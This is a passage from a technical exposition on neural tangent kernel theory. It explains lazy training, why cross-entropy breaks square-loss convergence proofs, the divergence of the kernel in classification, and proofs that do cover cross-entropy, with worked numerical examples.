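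Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave an early proof of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks. A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so they counted the hidden units that switch on or off. A unit can switch on a given input of length 1 only if its weight vector moves further than its initial distance from the switching point. If no unit's vector moves more than a small distance R, at most about 0.8R of the units can switch on any one input, on average. Fast convergence, in turn, limits each unit's movement to

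√n ‖r(0)‖/(√M λ_0)

This falls below the allowed distance once M is large enough, which completes the argument. Apart from their length, the only condition on the inputs is that no two are parallel, which guarantees that λ_0 is positive.

Du and colleagues need a width M of order n⁶/(λ_0⁴δ³) for their proof to work with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10^18. In their simulations with 1,000 random examples, wider networks converged faster, fewer units switched, and the largest movement of any unit was smaller. These trends match the theory, even though no real network is as wide as the theorem requires.

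Random batches make the guarantee even weaker. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues also proves exponential convergence for stochastic gradient descent, but in a ball whose radius is larger by a factor of at least √n/δ. For n = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.1, that factor is more than 2,000, and the width formula raises it to the eighth power or higher.

### A worked case

Suppose there are 100 training examples with an initial error of 1 on each, so ‖r(0)‖ = 10 and the loss starts at 50. Suppose also that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel starts at λ_0 = 1 and must stay above μ = 0.5, that G = 5, and that the second-derivative norm H is at most 1/√M throughout the ball.

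- The loss falls at least as fast as 50 exp(−t), so it is below 0.00005 by t = 13.8.
- The path is no longer than √(2 × 50/0.5) = 14.1, which is the radius of the ball.
- Every solution is at least 10/5 = 2 away from the start.
- The kernel condition is 2 × 5 × 10 × 14.1/√M ≤ 0.5, which holds for M of at least 8 million.

If the weights travel the full distance of 14.1, the 8 million hidden units each move by about 0.005 (root mean square), compared with starting weights of about 1. Widening the network shrinks each unit's movement but not the total distance.

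The required width also depends on how tightly we bound the path. Liu and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent uses a radius of 2G‖r(0)‖/μ, which is 200 here, so the required width would be 1.6 billion.

### Three premises

The proof relies on three premises:

- **A solution at a finite distance.** Some finite weights must fit every target exactly. PL* throughout a ball of radius √(2ℒ(0)/μ) guarantees such weights inside it. Conversely, if no finite weights bring the loss to zero, PL* must fail somewhere in that ball, whatever μ is.
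- **PL* along the whole path.** One positive μ has to work from the start of training to the end. If the best available constant shrinks towards zero as training goes on, neither the exponential rate nor the bound on the path follows.
- **A radius fixed before the width is chosen.** For any given radius, a wide enough network is nearly linear in the ball, but the theorem provides no single width that works for every radius. With square loss the order of choice causes no difficulty, because the radius depends on the initial loss and on μ, and neither grows with the width.

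Square loss satisfies all three in a wide enough network with distinct, non-parallel inputs, whereas cross-entropy on separable data satisfies none of them.

### Lazy training as a matter of scale

A model can be kept close to its linear approximation during training by making it wide or by multiplying its output by a large enough number α. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the second method works for almost any smooth model whose initial output is zero. They called training that stays close to the linear approximation lazy training.

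With a larger multiplier, a smaller change in the weights is enough to reach the same targets. For a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/α, and the scaled outputs differ from those of the linear approximation by an amount of the same order. For square loss, Chizat and colleagues measure laziness by the ratio

(initial error) × (norm of the second derivatives)/(norm of the gradient)²

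Training is lazy when this ratio is far below 1. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the second derivatives by α and the squared gradient by α², so the ratio falls as 1/α as long as the initial error stays the same.

In a homogeneous network, larger starting weights have the same effect. The table shows the two-weight model again, with output ab and target 1, for three starting points that each give an initial output of zero.

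| Start | Ratio | Kernel at start | Kernel at end | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.01 | 100 | 100.02 | 0.10 |
| (2, 0) | 0.25 | 4 | 4.47 | 0.49 |
| (0.1, 0) | 100 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.35 |

The kernel stays practically constant when training starts at (10, 0), so the model is lazy. It grows 200-fold when training starts at (0.1, 0). Gradient flow still finds a solution in that case, but a theory that treats the kernel as fixed would describe its path badly.

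Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that rescaling does not explain why wide networks are nearly linear. Rescaling makes the initial error small relative to the scale of the model. But a wide network with the usual random weights has an initial output of order 1, so its initial error is not small, and its weights travel a total distance that does not vanish as width grows. They attributed the near-linearity to the second derivatives, which do shrink with width. The disagreement is more about the cause than the mathematics. Chizat and colleagues also calculated that, for two-layer networks under the usual scaling, the ratio falls like 1/√M without any added multiplier. If the output is instead divided by M, the ratio need not shrink, and the hidden units keep moving at any width.

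### What laziness costs in accuracy

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain the success of real networks. They trained widened versions of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, once normally and once with α = 10^7. In the α = 10^7 runs, every hidden unit responded to the same inputs after training as before, which strongly suggests that the network had become effectively linear in its weights.

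| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

In a separate series of runs with square loss, the accuracy of VGG-11 fell as α increased and then levelled off.

The lazy networks did not fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a poorly conditioned kernel, whose smallest eigenvalues are tiny compared with its largest, so that parts of the error hardly shrink in any practical training time. Some of the gap in test accuracy is therefore probably due to poor optimisation. Other methods with fixed features did much better on the same dataset, at 82.3% and 84.2%, and a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4%. The experiment is good evidence that these successful networks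 were not lazy, but its lazy networks performed worse than models with fixed features have to.

In later experiments, the better kind of training depended on the architecture. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) compared lazy training with feature training on two-class image problems with 10,000 training examples. Convolutional networks tended to do better when their features changed, while fully connected networks generally did better when lazy. One exception was a fully connected network trained on MNIST digits reduced to ten numbers each, which did better when its features changed. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) proposed an explanation for the fully connected case. Lazy training produces smoother predictors, which suit images because slightly deforming a picture rarely changes its class. Feature learning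 can concentrate the network on a few directions and lose this smoothness.

More recent experiments cast doubt on how well the theory describes even very wide networks. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units on simulated data with 15 input features. In theory, such a network should predict about as well as kernel regression, which fits the data directly with the infinite-width tangent kernel. The networks' average errors were 0.207 and 0.192, against about 0.063 for regression with the matching kernels. The data came from the tangent kernel itself, which could favour regression, but this should have helped the networks equally if the two methods were equivalent. Incomplete training may also explain the gap, because errors in directions with small eigenvalues take a long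 time to disappear.

The tangent kernel accounts for changes to the hidden weights, so it is richer than the kernel of a network that trains only its last layer. But in the lazy regime its features stay fixed throughout training. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) describes this as deliberately suppressing feature learning, and notes that researchers developed μP, the layer-by-layer scaling scheme, to preserve feature learning as width grows. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also acknowledges doubts about the kernel's practical value, but proposes a different definition of features under which they evolve during lazy training.

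## Why cross-entropy breaks these proofs

In the square-loss proofs, the tangent kernel starts with a positive smallest eigenvalue, so the linear approximation of the network can produce any outputs on the training examples. It can therefore match every target exactly, which minimises the square loss. With cross-entropy and one-hot labels, the same condition makes the training data separable, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and the proofs' remaining premises fail as a result.

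### No solution inside any ball

Training that drives the cross-entropy towards zero eventually moves the weights outside any ball of fixed radius. Belkin therefore concludes that no network is wide enough to be nearly linear on a region containing the whole training path, however tightly we control its second derivatives.

The worked case from the previous section had 100 examples, output gradients that stretch no vector by more than a factor of 5, and second derivatives of norm at most 1/√M, where M is the width. To keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue above 0.5 in a ball of radius R, M had to be at least 40,000R², so the required width grows with the square of the radius.

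Now suppose the loss is two-class cross-entropy and all the outputs start at zero. Because the logistic loss is convex, an average loss of ε requires an average margin of at least about log(1/ε). The vector of 100 outputs must therefore move by at least 10 log(1/ε), and the weights must move by at least a fifth of that, or 2 log(1/ε).

| Average loss | Minimum distance from the start | Width needed for a ball of that radius |
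|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 7.6 million |
| 0.000001 | 27.6 | 31 million |
| 10^−12 | 55.3 | 122 million |

Each loss in the table has a sufficient width, but no width is sufficient for all of them.

Belkin's argument shows that the square-loss proof no longer applies, but not that a real network stops behaving like its linear approximation. The weights of a linear model trained with cross-entropy also leave every ball, yet its kernel is constant, so leaving every ball does not prove that the kernel changes.

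### A PL* constant that shrinks to zero

Let s be the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs, with one entry per example. By the chain rule,

‖∇ℒ‖² = s·Ks ≥ λ_min(K) ‖s‖²

where K is the tangent kernel. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, use this inequality to split PL* into two requirements. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue must stay positive, and the loss must satisfy a similar condition as a function of the outputs alone. When the infimum of the loss is zero, that condition is ½‖s‖² ≥ cℒ for some fixed c > 0. Extra width can help with the kernel, but it has no effect on the condition on the loss.

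Square loss satisfies the condition with c = 1, because the slopes are the errors r_i, and ½ Σ r_i² is the loss. For the logistic loss of one example with label +1 and logit u, the slope is −1/(1 + exp(u)). The ratio of half the squared slope to the loss then falls towards zero as u grows:

| Logit u | Loss | Half the squared slope, divided by the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |
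| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000001 |

At large u, the slope and the loss are both close to exp(−u) in size, so the squared slope divided by twice the loss is about half the loss. This ratio approaches zero as u grows, so it has no positive lower bound, even if the kernel stays fixed.

A growing kernel could in principle compensate. Each slope is smaller in size than the loss on the same example, so ‖s‖² is at most ℒ², where ℒ is the total loss. Therefore

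½‖∇ℒ‖² ≤ ½ λ_max(K) ℒ²

where λ_max(K) is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. For PL* to hold with a constant μ, this eigenvalue would have to be at least 2μ/ℒ. In the homogeneous networks that Lyu and Li studied, the kernel grows only like a power of log(1/ℒ), with an exponent below 2. At a loss of one in a million, 1/ℒ is a million, while the square of log(1/ℒ) is only 191.

Without PL*, the loss no longer decays exponentially. Under gradient flow it falls at the rate ‖∇ℒ‖², which is at most λ_max(K)ℒ². If the kernel is constant, dividing by ℒ² and integrating gives

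ℒ(t) ≥ 1/(1/ℒ(0) + λ_max(K) t)

so the loss cannot fall faster than 1/t. The loss of the one-weight model, whose kernel is always 1, falls at almost exactly this rate. Reducing it from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes about a million units of time. With square loss and the same kernel, it takes about 3.5.

### A path of unlimited length

For one example with a constant kernel k, the output gradient has a fixed direction and length √k. The weights of the linear approximation therefore move in a straight line, and the distance they travel is the change in the logit divided by √k. The logit grows like log t, so this distance does too.

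The square-loss formula for the path length, √(2ℒ(0)/μ), greatly overestimates this growth. Suppose k = 1, the logit starts at 0, and μ is the smallest ratio that training has reached so far. The formula then gives a path length of about 20 when the logit reaches 5 and about 247 when it reaches 10, whereas the true lengths are 5 and 10.

With several examples, the linear approximation is a linear model whose features are the output gradients at initialisation. The max-margin theorem implies that the distance of its weights from initialisation also grows like log t. The length of their path grows no faster than that, because their speed is at most √λ_max(K) times the loss, which falls like 1/t.

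This growth is slow, but it removes the radius that the square-loss proof fixes before choosing the width.

### A gap that width cannot close

The calculations with a constant kernel describe the linear approximation. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that the network's own kernel must change during training. They consider gradient flow on the two-class cross-entropy for fully connected ReLU networks with M units in every hidden layer, with or without residual connections. At the random starting weights, the kernel converges to a fixed infinite-width kernel as M grows. Let λ_0 now be the smallest eigenvalue of that limiting kernel on the n training inputs.

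Yu and colleagues show that λ_0 is positive whenever the inputs are distinct. The networks have bias terms, which act like an extra feature equal to 1 in every input. With this feature added, no two distinct inputs are parallel, so the cosine of the angle between them is below 1 in absolute value. A key part of the kernel is a sum of powers of these cosines, with non-negative coefficients, infinitely many of which are positive. When the cosines are raised to a high enough power, their matrix has 1s on the diagonal and values near 0 elsewhere, so it is close to the identity and all its eigenvalues are positive.

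They then prove two theorems:

- If the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel stays above some positive constant throughout training, the outputs at all the training points go to infinity in size.
- At every finite width, and from any starting weights, some entry of the kernel matrix differs from its infinite-width value by at least λ_0/(2n²) at some time during training.

For 1,000 examples and λ_0 = 1, the guaranteed difference is 0.0000005, too small to affect predictions noticeably. It matters because it doesn't depend on the width M, so with cross-entropy no bound that covers the whole of training can go to zero as M grows. With square loss, by contrast, widening the network can make the largest difference over the whole of training as small as we like. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) relies on such a bound for fully connected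 ReLU networks. The bound is proportional to M^(−1/12) √(log M), which goes to zero slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 4,096 times the width.

This effect is separate from the kernel change that a nonlinear output function such as softmax causes. Yu and colleagues define the kernel from the logits, before any softmax, so their result concerns the loss and unlimited training time.

### The proof by contradiction

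Suppose that every entry of the kernel matrix stays within λ_0/(2n²) of its infinite-width value forever. There are n² entries, so the differences add up to at most λ_0/2, and the smallest eigenvalue never falls below λ_0/2. A weaker assumption is enough to keep this eigenvalue positive. If every entry is within δ of its limit, the square root of the sum of squared differences is at most nδ, so the eigenvalue stays positive for any δ below λ_0/n. The rest of the argument works unchanged and gives a lower bound of λ_0/n, which is 0.001 in the example above.

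Yu and colleagues next use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases during training. Let u_i be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on example i. The function is

V = −Σ log(1 − u_i)

Because 1 − u_i is the probability of the correct class, V is the cross-entropy loss. The proof sketch omits the minus sign, as does the sketch in the conference version, *Divergence of Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025). Without it, V would be negative and rise. The appendix to the revised paper has the correct sign.

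The slope of the loss with respect to output i has size u_i, so under gradient flow

dV/dt ≤ −(λ_0/2) Σ u_i²

V falls but can't go below zero, so it converges. Suppose its limit V* were positive. At every moment, at least one example would have a loss of V*/n or more, and so a u_i of at least 1 − exp(−V*/n). V would then always fall at some fixed positive rate or faster and would eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V goes to zero and every margin goes to infinity, which proves the theorem about the outputs.

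The remaining step is to show that infinite outputs make the kernel infinite. In a fully connected network, the output on an input x is the sum, over the M units of the last hidden layer, of each unit's activation a_j times its output weight v_j. Because M is finite, the product a_j v_j has no upper limit for at least one unit. Either a_j grows without bound, or v_j does at times when the unit is active.

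The derivative of the output with respect to v_j is a_j, and its derivative with respect to the unit's bias is √(2/M) v_j when the unit is active. The kernel's diagonal entry K(x, x) is the sum of all the squared derivatives, so it is unbounded in both cases. This contradicts the assumption that K(x, x) stays close to a finite value. The proof for residual networks is similar.

The two cases can be combined into one inequality, which shows the role of width. With both sums over the active units,

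K(x, x) ≥ Σ a_j² + (2/M) Σ v_j² ≥ 2√(2/M) |f(x)|

where f(x) is the output. If K(x, x) starts at κ, it must have grown by the time |f(x)| exceeds 0.35κ√M. For κ = 10 and M = 2,000, that is a logit of 158 and a loss of about 10^−69. While the kernel is nearly constant, the logits grow like log t, so getting there takes a time exponential in √M. The inequality gives only the latest point at which the kernel must have moved, and it can move much earlier.

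### Six points and MNIST

Yu and colleagues tested the fully connected network on six points spaced evenly around a circle, with alternating labels. A wide network can separate these classes, though a straight line cannot. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units and trained for 10,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs at all six points diverged during training. The researchers also fixed one input at (1, 0), moved the other around the circle, and plotted the kernel at several epochs. The kernel moved further and further from its starting values, although before training it had become more stable as they increased the width from 200 to 2,000.

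They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, for 100,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.5. The kernel values at three points diverged during training. Plenk and colleagues repeated this test and again saw the kernel diverge with one-hot labels, but not when they used label smoothing or penalised movement away from the starting weights.

These runs support the theorem, but they don't show how the kernel's movement depends on width, because each experiment used only one width. A finite run also can't show whether the kernel goes to infinity or eventually levels off.

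### Whether the kernel goes to infinity

Yu and colleagues concede that they have proved only a lower bound on how far the kernel moves. Their experiments suggest that the kernel tends to infinity, but they have neither proved this nor ruled it out, and they give no rate. Their theorem about the outputs doesn't settle the question because it assumes that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant. They derive this bound only from the assumption that the kernel hardly moves, which they then refute. In a real run, the eigenvalue might instead fall towards zero while the kernel stays finite. The kernel would then move away from its infinite-width value without diverging.

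For homogeneous networks of order L, Lyu and Li's results settle the question once training has fitted the data. If q is the margin of a training example and r is the weight norm, Euler's identity gives w·∇q = Lq. Since w·∇q is at most r‖∇q‖, the kernel's diagonal entry for that example satisfies

K(x, x) = ‖∇q‖² ≥ L²q²/r²

Lyu and Li proved that once the total loss is below log 2, q stays above a positive constant times r^L, and r goes to infinity. The kernel entry therefore grows at least as fast as r^(2L−2), which goes to infinity like (log t)^(2−2/L) when L is 2 or more. This argument doesn't cover the networks of Yu and colleagues, because their bias terms make them non-homogeneous.

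### The order of limits

Yu and colleagues keep the width fixed and let training continue forever. They contrast this with earlier work on cross-entropy that kept the training time fixed and let the width grow, a setting in which the kernel does stay nearly constant. Both results hold, because a fixed training time T restores a radius that we can choose before the width. The path length is the integral of ‖∇ℒ‖ over time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the square root of T times the integral of ‖∇ℒ‖², and that integral is the total fall in the loss. Therefore

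path length up to time T ≤ √(T ℒ(0))

With T = 1,000 and 100 examples that each start with a loss of log 2, the bound is 263. It doesn't grow with the width, so a wide enough network is nearly linear throughout the ball. But the bound does grow with T, and the theorem of Yu and colleagues shows that no finite width works for all T. Proofs avoid this problem if they follow training only until it reaches a chosen positive loss, or if they change the objective.

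The same distinction applies when large starting weights, rather than width, make training lazy. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) notes that for the logistic loss, the regime depends on the starting scale and the training loss together.

The two-weight model from the previous section has output ab and kernel a² + b². If we train it with cross-entropy on one example with label +1, starting at (a, b) = (A, 0), gradient flow keeps a² − b² equal to A². The kernel at logit f is therefore √(A⁴ + 4f²), which is double its initial value when f reaches about 0.87A².

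| Start | Kernel at start | Logit when the kernel has doubled | Loss at that point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| (5, 0) | 25 | 21.7 | 4 × 10^−10 | 5 × 10^7 |
| (10, 0) | 100 | 86.6 | 2 × 10^−38 | 2 × 10^35 |

When training starts from (10, 0), the kernel is still only 102 when the logit is 10 and the loss is 0.000045. The kernel eventually goes to infinity, but an ordinary run would stop long before it changed much.

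In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) found the same exponential boundary in a family of larger models. In a diagonal linear network of depth D, each input feature has the coefficient p^D − q^D, where p and q are trained weights that both start at α. Under the exponential loss, for large α, the network follows its linear approximation until the loss falls to about exp(−cα^D), for some constant c. Under square loss, in the limit of large α, it follows the approximation throughout training.

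The order of the limits can also change the predictions. For example, when D = 2 and the only training example is (3, 1), with label +1, the coefficients point along (3, 1) if α goes to infinity before the training time does. This direction gives the largest margin for a given Euclidean norm. If the training time goes to infinity first, they point along (1, 0), which gives the largest margin for a given sum of absolute values. The two classifiers assign the input (1, −4) to opposite classes.

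For finite α, gradient flow moves gradually from one direction to the other. The ratio of the two coefficients starts near 3 and grows without limit, and the prediction for (1, −4) switches when the ratio passes 4. The switch happens at a loss of about 0.000002 with α = 1 and about 10^−51 with α = 3.

In simulations, Moroshko and colleagues found that some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses well below 10^−100. At moderate starting scales and realistic losses, the classifiers matched neither limit, even on tiny problems.

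## Convergence proofs that do cover cross-entropy

Training with cross-entropy eventually moves the weights outside any ball of fixed radius, but slowly, because the margins grow only like the logarithm of the training time. Theorists have still proved convergence in three ways: by stopping at a chosen positive loss, by following the weights after they leave the neighbourhood of the starting point, or by changing the objective so that the weights never leave it.

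### Stopping at a target loss

Consider the network's linear approximation at its starting weights, whose features are the output gradients. Suppose that moving a distance of 1 in some direction U raises every example's margin by at least γ. If the outputs start near zero, moving a distance D gives every example a margin of about γD or more, and so a loss of at most about exp(−γD). To bring the loss down to ε, it is enough to move

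D = log(1/ε)/γ

For γ = 0.1, this distance is 69 for a loss of 0.001 and 138 for a loss of 0.000001. In a proof, one can therefore choose ε first, which fixes the radius, and then choose a width that keeps the network nearly linear within that radius.

The margin γ plays the same role here as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ_0 does for square loss. With n examples, the best γ is at least √(λ_0/n). It can be much larger because a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of the decision boundary, while zero square loss requires matching each target exactly. For example, duplicating an example and its label makes λ_0 zero but leaves γ unchanged.

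Early convergence proofs for cross-entropy required extremely wide networks. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, list two that guarantee a test error of ε. Nitanda and Suzuki's proof for two-layer networks requires a width of order 1/ε², and Cao and Gu's proof for deep networks requires a width of order 1/ε^14. At ε = 0.01, these widths are 10^4 and 10^28, ignoring constant factors.

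Ji and Telgarsky reduced the dependence on ε to a power of log(1/ε). Their network has M hidden ReLU units with random starting weights, fixed output weights of ±1/√M, and inputs of length 1. Their margin assumption concerns the limit of infinite width. It requires a rule that assigns each possible starting weight vector a shift of length at most 1, such that the average effect of these shifts on every example's margin is at least γ. With n examples and a failure probability of 3δ, let

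D = (4/γ) × (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε))

The square root allows for the random outputs at the start. If M is at least 4096D²/γ⁶, then gradient descent with any fixed step size η up to 1 has an average training loss of at most ε over its first 2D²/(ηε) steps.

For 1,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required width is 8 × 10^14 for ε = 0.01 and 2.7 × 10^15 for ε = 0.000001. No real network is this wide. But reducing the target ε by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the width by only 3.4, whereas a width of order 1/ε² would grow by a factor of 100 million.

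### How the margin keeps the width small

The proof compares the weights w(t) with a fixed point u, which lies a distance of at most D from the start in the separating direction. Let ℒ be the average training loss, and let ℒ_t(u) be the loss at u of the network's linear approximation at w(t). For η ≤ 1,

‖w(t+1) − u‖² ≤ ‖w(t) − u‖² − ηℒ(w(t)) + 2ηℒ_t(u)

This follows from expanding the square on the left. The logistic loss is convex and the network is homogeneous in its hidden weights, so the inner product of the gradient with w(t) − u is at least ℒ(w(t)) − ℒ_t(u). The squared length of the gradient is at most ℒ(w(t)), because the absolute slope of the logistic loss is at most 1 and at most the loss itself.

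As long as few hidden units have switched on or off for any example, ℒ_t(u) is at most ε/4. Adding up the inequality over T steps then gives

average loss ≤ D²/(ηT) + ε/2

which equals ε at T = 2D²/(ηε). The same sum shows that w(t) stays within √2 D of u, and therefore within about 2.4D of the start.

It remains to show that few units switch, which requires a bound on how far each unit moves. That distance is at most 1/√M times the sum, over all steps, of η times the average size of the slopes. Earlier proofs bounded this sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces a factor of √T. Since T is at least of order 1/ε, those proofs needed a width that grows as a power of 1/ε.

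Ji and Telgarsky use the margin to avoid this factor. Each step moves the weights along U by at least a constant times γη times the average slope. The total progress along U cannot exceed 2.4D, so the sum of the slopes is at most of order D/γ, regardless of the number of steps. No unit moves further than 4D/(γ√M).

The theorem is much weaker when the margin γ is small, because the required width grows like 1/γ⁸. If the labels are random, γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, so the required width grows at least like n⁴. The margin is larger when the labels follow a simple rule. For data that a linear classifier separates with margin γ_0, γ is at least γ_0/2. In a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem, where the label depends on two of d features, γ is at least 1/(60d), even though there are 2^d possible examples.

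Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable in proofs that start from the linear approximation. Suppose four examples from the same exclusive-or problem, with d ≥ 20, differ only in the two features that matter. If a network has at most √(d−2)/4 hidden units, then with probability 1/2 its starting gradients cannot separate them. Gradient descent might still succeed with so few units, but proving it would take a different argument.

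The theorem also leads to a guarantee that about 1/(γ⁴ε²) training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a test error of ε at the step with the lowest training loss.

### Following the weights after they leave

Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, prove that gradient descent can drive the loss to zero at a fixed width. Their network has M hidden units. Training adjusts the hidden weights and biases, while the output weights stay fixed, half at +1 and half at −1. The activation is a ReLU with its corner smoothed into a short quadratic curve, and all inputs have length 1.

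Their theorem has two conditions:

- The average training loss starts at or below 1/n^(1+C), where C is an absolute constant.
- Each step size is a small enough fixed multiple of log²(1/ℒ), so the steps grow as the loss falls.

The loss after t steps is then at most a constant divided by t. The theorem requires no minimum network width and assumes nothing about the geometry of the data beyond what the small starting loss implies.

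The first condition is strict. For 1,000 examples, the proof's lower bound on the gradient, as written, requires an average loss of about 10^−22. Lyu and Li's threshold for homogeneous networks is far looser, a total loss below log 2. But their gradient descent result excludes the ReLU and this smoothed version of it.

The proof replaces PL*, which bounds the squared gradient below by a multiple of the loss, with

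‖∇ℒ‖ ≥ (5/6) × ℒ log(1/ℒ)/‖w‖

This bound comes from the inner product of the gradient with the weights, as in the earlier argument using Euler's identity for homogeneous networks. The smoothed ReLU is only approximately homogeneous, which adds a correction of at most ℒ/‖w‖. This is small compared with the main term when log(1/ℒ) is large.

The curvature of the loss is also at most 2.5Mℒ, so the loss surface flattens as training proceeds and larger steps remain safe. The ratio log²(1/ℒ)/‖w‖ never decreases, so the weight norm grows at most in proportion to log²(1/ℒ). With the chosen step sizes, each step then lowers the loss by at least a constant times ℒ². The loss therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t, whereas PL* would give exponential decay.

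### Reaching a small enough loss

A separate first phase has to bring the loss below the threshold. Chatterji and colleagues give an example in which one gradient step is enough. The inputs form four tight clusters of nearly equal size, two per class, and clusters from opposite classes point in nearly perpendicular or opposing directions.

At the random starting weights, each hidden unit responds to about half of the inputs. For any example, the units that push the output towards the correct label roughly cancel those that push it away. One gradient step strengthens the helpful units and weakens the harmful ones. The step size is slightly smaller than 1/√M, but the changes add up over M units, so the margin grows almost like √M. The loss after one step is at most exp(−cM^a), for any a below 1/2 and some constant c > 0. A width that grows like a power of log n is therefore enough for the starting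 condition. Under weaker assumptions about the clusters, Li and Liang's earlier kernel analysis only gives a loss that shrinks like a power of 1/M.

A kernel proof can also serve as the first phase, because that phase only has to reach one fixed loss. Ji and Telgarsky state their result for gradient descent, but the same comparison with u works for gradient flow and shows that the average loss falls below (log 2)/n with a width of order log²n/γ⁸. Their network is homogeneous of order 1 in its hidden weights, so Lyu and Li's theorem then applies and shows that the loss goes to zero at the same width.

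A fixed finite width can therefore be enough to drive cross-entropy to zero. But the proof uses the network's linear approximation only in the first phase, so it can't use that approximation to predict how the final classifier behaves on new inputs.

### A penalty on distance from the start

The third approach is to change the objective. Plenk and colleagues add a penalty on the distance from the starting weights w(0), with strength λ > 0:

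ℒ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w(0)‖²

Here ℒ is the cross-entropy summed over the examples, and the labels may be one-hot. Their theorem covers gradient flow on wide networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer. With high probability over the starting weights, the network's logits differ from those of its linear approximation, trained in the same way, by at most a constant times

(log M)^c/√M

where M is the width and c depends only on the architecture. The bound holds at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region. Yu and colleagues' negative result rules out such a guarantee for ordinary cross-entropy.

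The penalty fixes the radius before the width. It is zero at the start and the objective never rises, so (λ/2)‖w(t) − w(0)‖² is at most ℒ(w(0)), which gives

‖w(t) − w(0)‖ ≤ √(2ℒ(w(0))/λ)

With 100 examples that each start at a loss of log 2, and λ = 0.01, the weights stay within a distance of 118 of their initial values at every network width.

To prove convergence, Plenk and colleagues split the curvature of the objective into three parts. The penalty contributes λ in every direction. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so its part is never negative. The network's curvature can be negative, but its magnitude is at most of order (log M)^c/√M. In a wide enough network, the total is at least λ/2 throughout the ball, so the gradient shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt/2) and the weights converge.

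The penalty also keeps the training loss above zero. For one example with kernel 1 and an initial logit of 0, the linear approximation behaves like the one-weight model with an L2 penalty. With λ = 0.01, it settles at a logit of 3.4 and a loss of 0.034. As the penalty weakens, the logit grows only about as fast as log(1/λ).

Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, does not have the same effect. It gives cross-entropy a finite minimum, but not one near the starting weights. In the theorem's scaling, a million weights drawn from a standard normal distribution have a norm of about 1,000, so shrinking them moves the network a distance that grows with its size. Plenk and colleagues cite a result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that, in the limit of infinite width, gradient flow with weight decay ends with a network whose output is zero everywhere.

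The loss also has to be convex in the logits. Square loss on the softmax probabilities is not, and the penalised objective can then have two local minima. With a single example, target probability 0.5, kernel 1, initial logit 5.5 and λ = 0.01, they are at logits of about 0.98 and 5.24. The objective is lower at 5.24, where the predicted probability is 0.995.

### Targets that are all positive

Plenk and colleagues prove the same kind of bound without a penalty if every class has a positive target probability, as with label smoothing. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the loss, so for the standard softmax they compare the logits after subtracting their average. The predicted probabilities are then equally close.

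Positive targets restore the condition on the loss that one-hot labels violate. Let q be the smallest target. The total loss never rises above its starting value, so no predicted probability can fall below exp(−ℒ(w(0))/q). Let p_k be the predicted probabilities and t_k the targets. The amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum is at most the sum of

(p_k − t_k)²/p_k

over all classes and examples. The numerators are the squared slopes of the loss with respect to the logits, and the denominators now have a positive lower bound. So half the squared slope is at least a fixed positive constant times the excess loss. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue then carries this over to the weights, as in the proofs for square loss.

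This constant can be extremely small. For 100 two-class examples that start at zero logits with targets 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives about 10^−301. Calculating the constant directly gives about 0.0001, so the formula greatly underestimates it here. Even 0.0001 is far below the constant of 1 for square loss, and both the guaranteed radius and the required width grow as the constant shrinks.

Plenk and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' MNIST test with each of the two remedies. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the tangent kernel stayed almost constant, even though the network was fairly narrow. With label smoothing and no penalty, the kernel moved noticeably from its starting value before settling. Plenk and colleagues expected this, because the theorem requires a wider network when the constant is small.

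The experiment supports the theorem's claim about the kernel, but it is not evidence that either remedy improves accuracy. Chizat and colleagues found in experiments that keeping image networks close to their linear approximation made them much less accurate.

### Logits that grow with width

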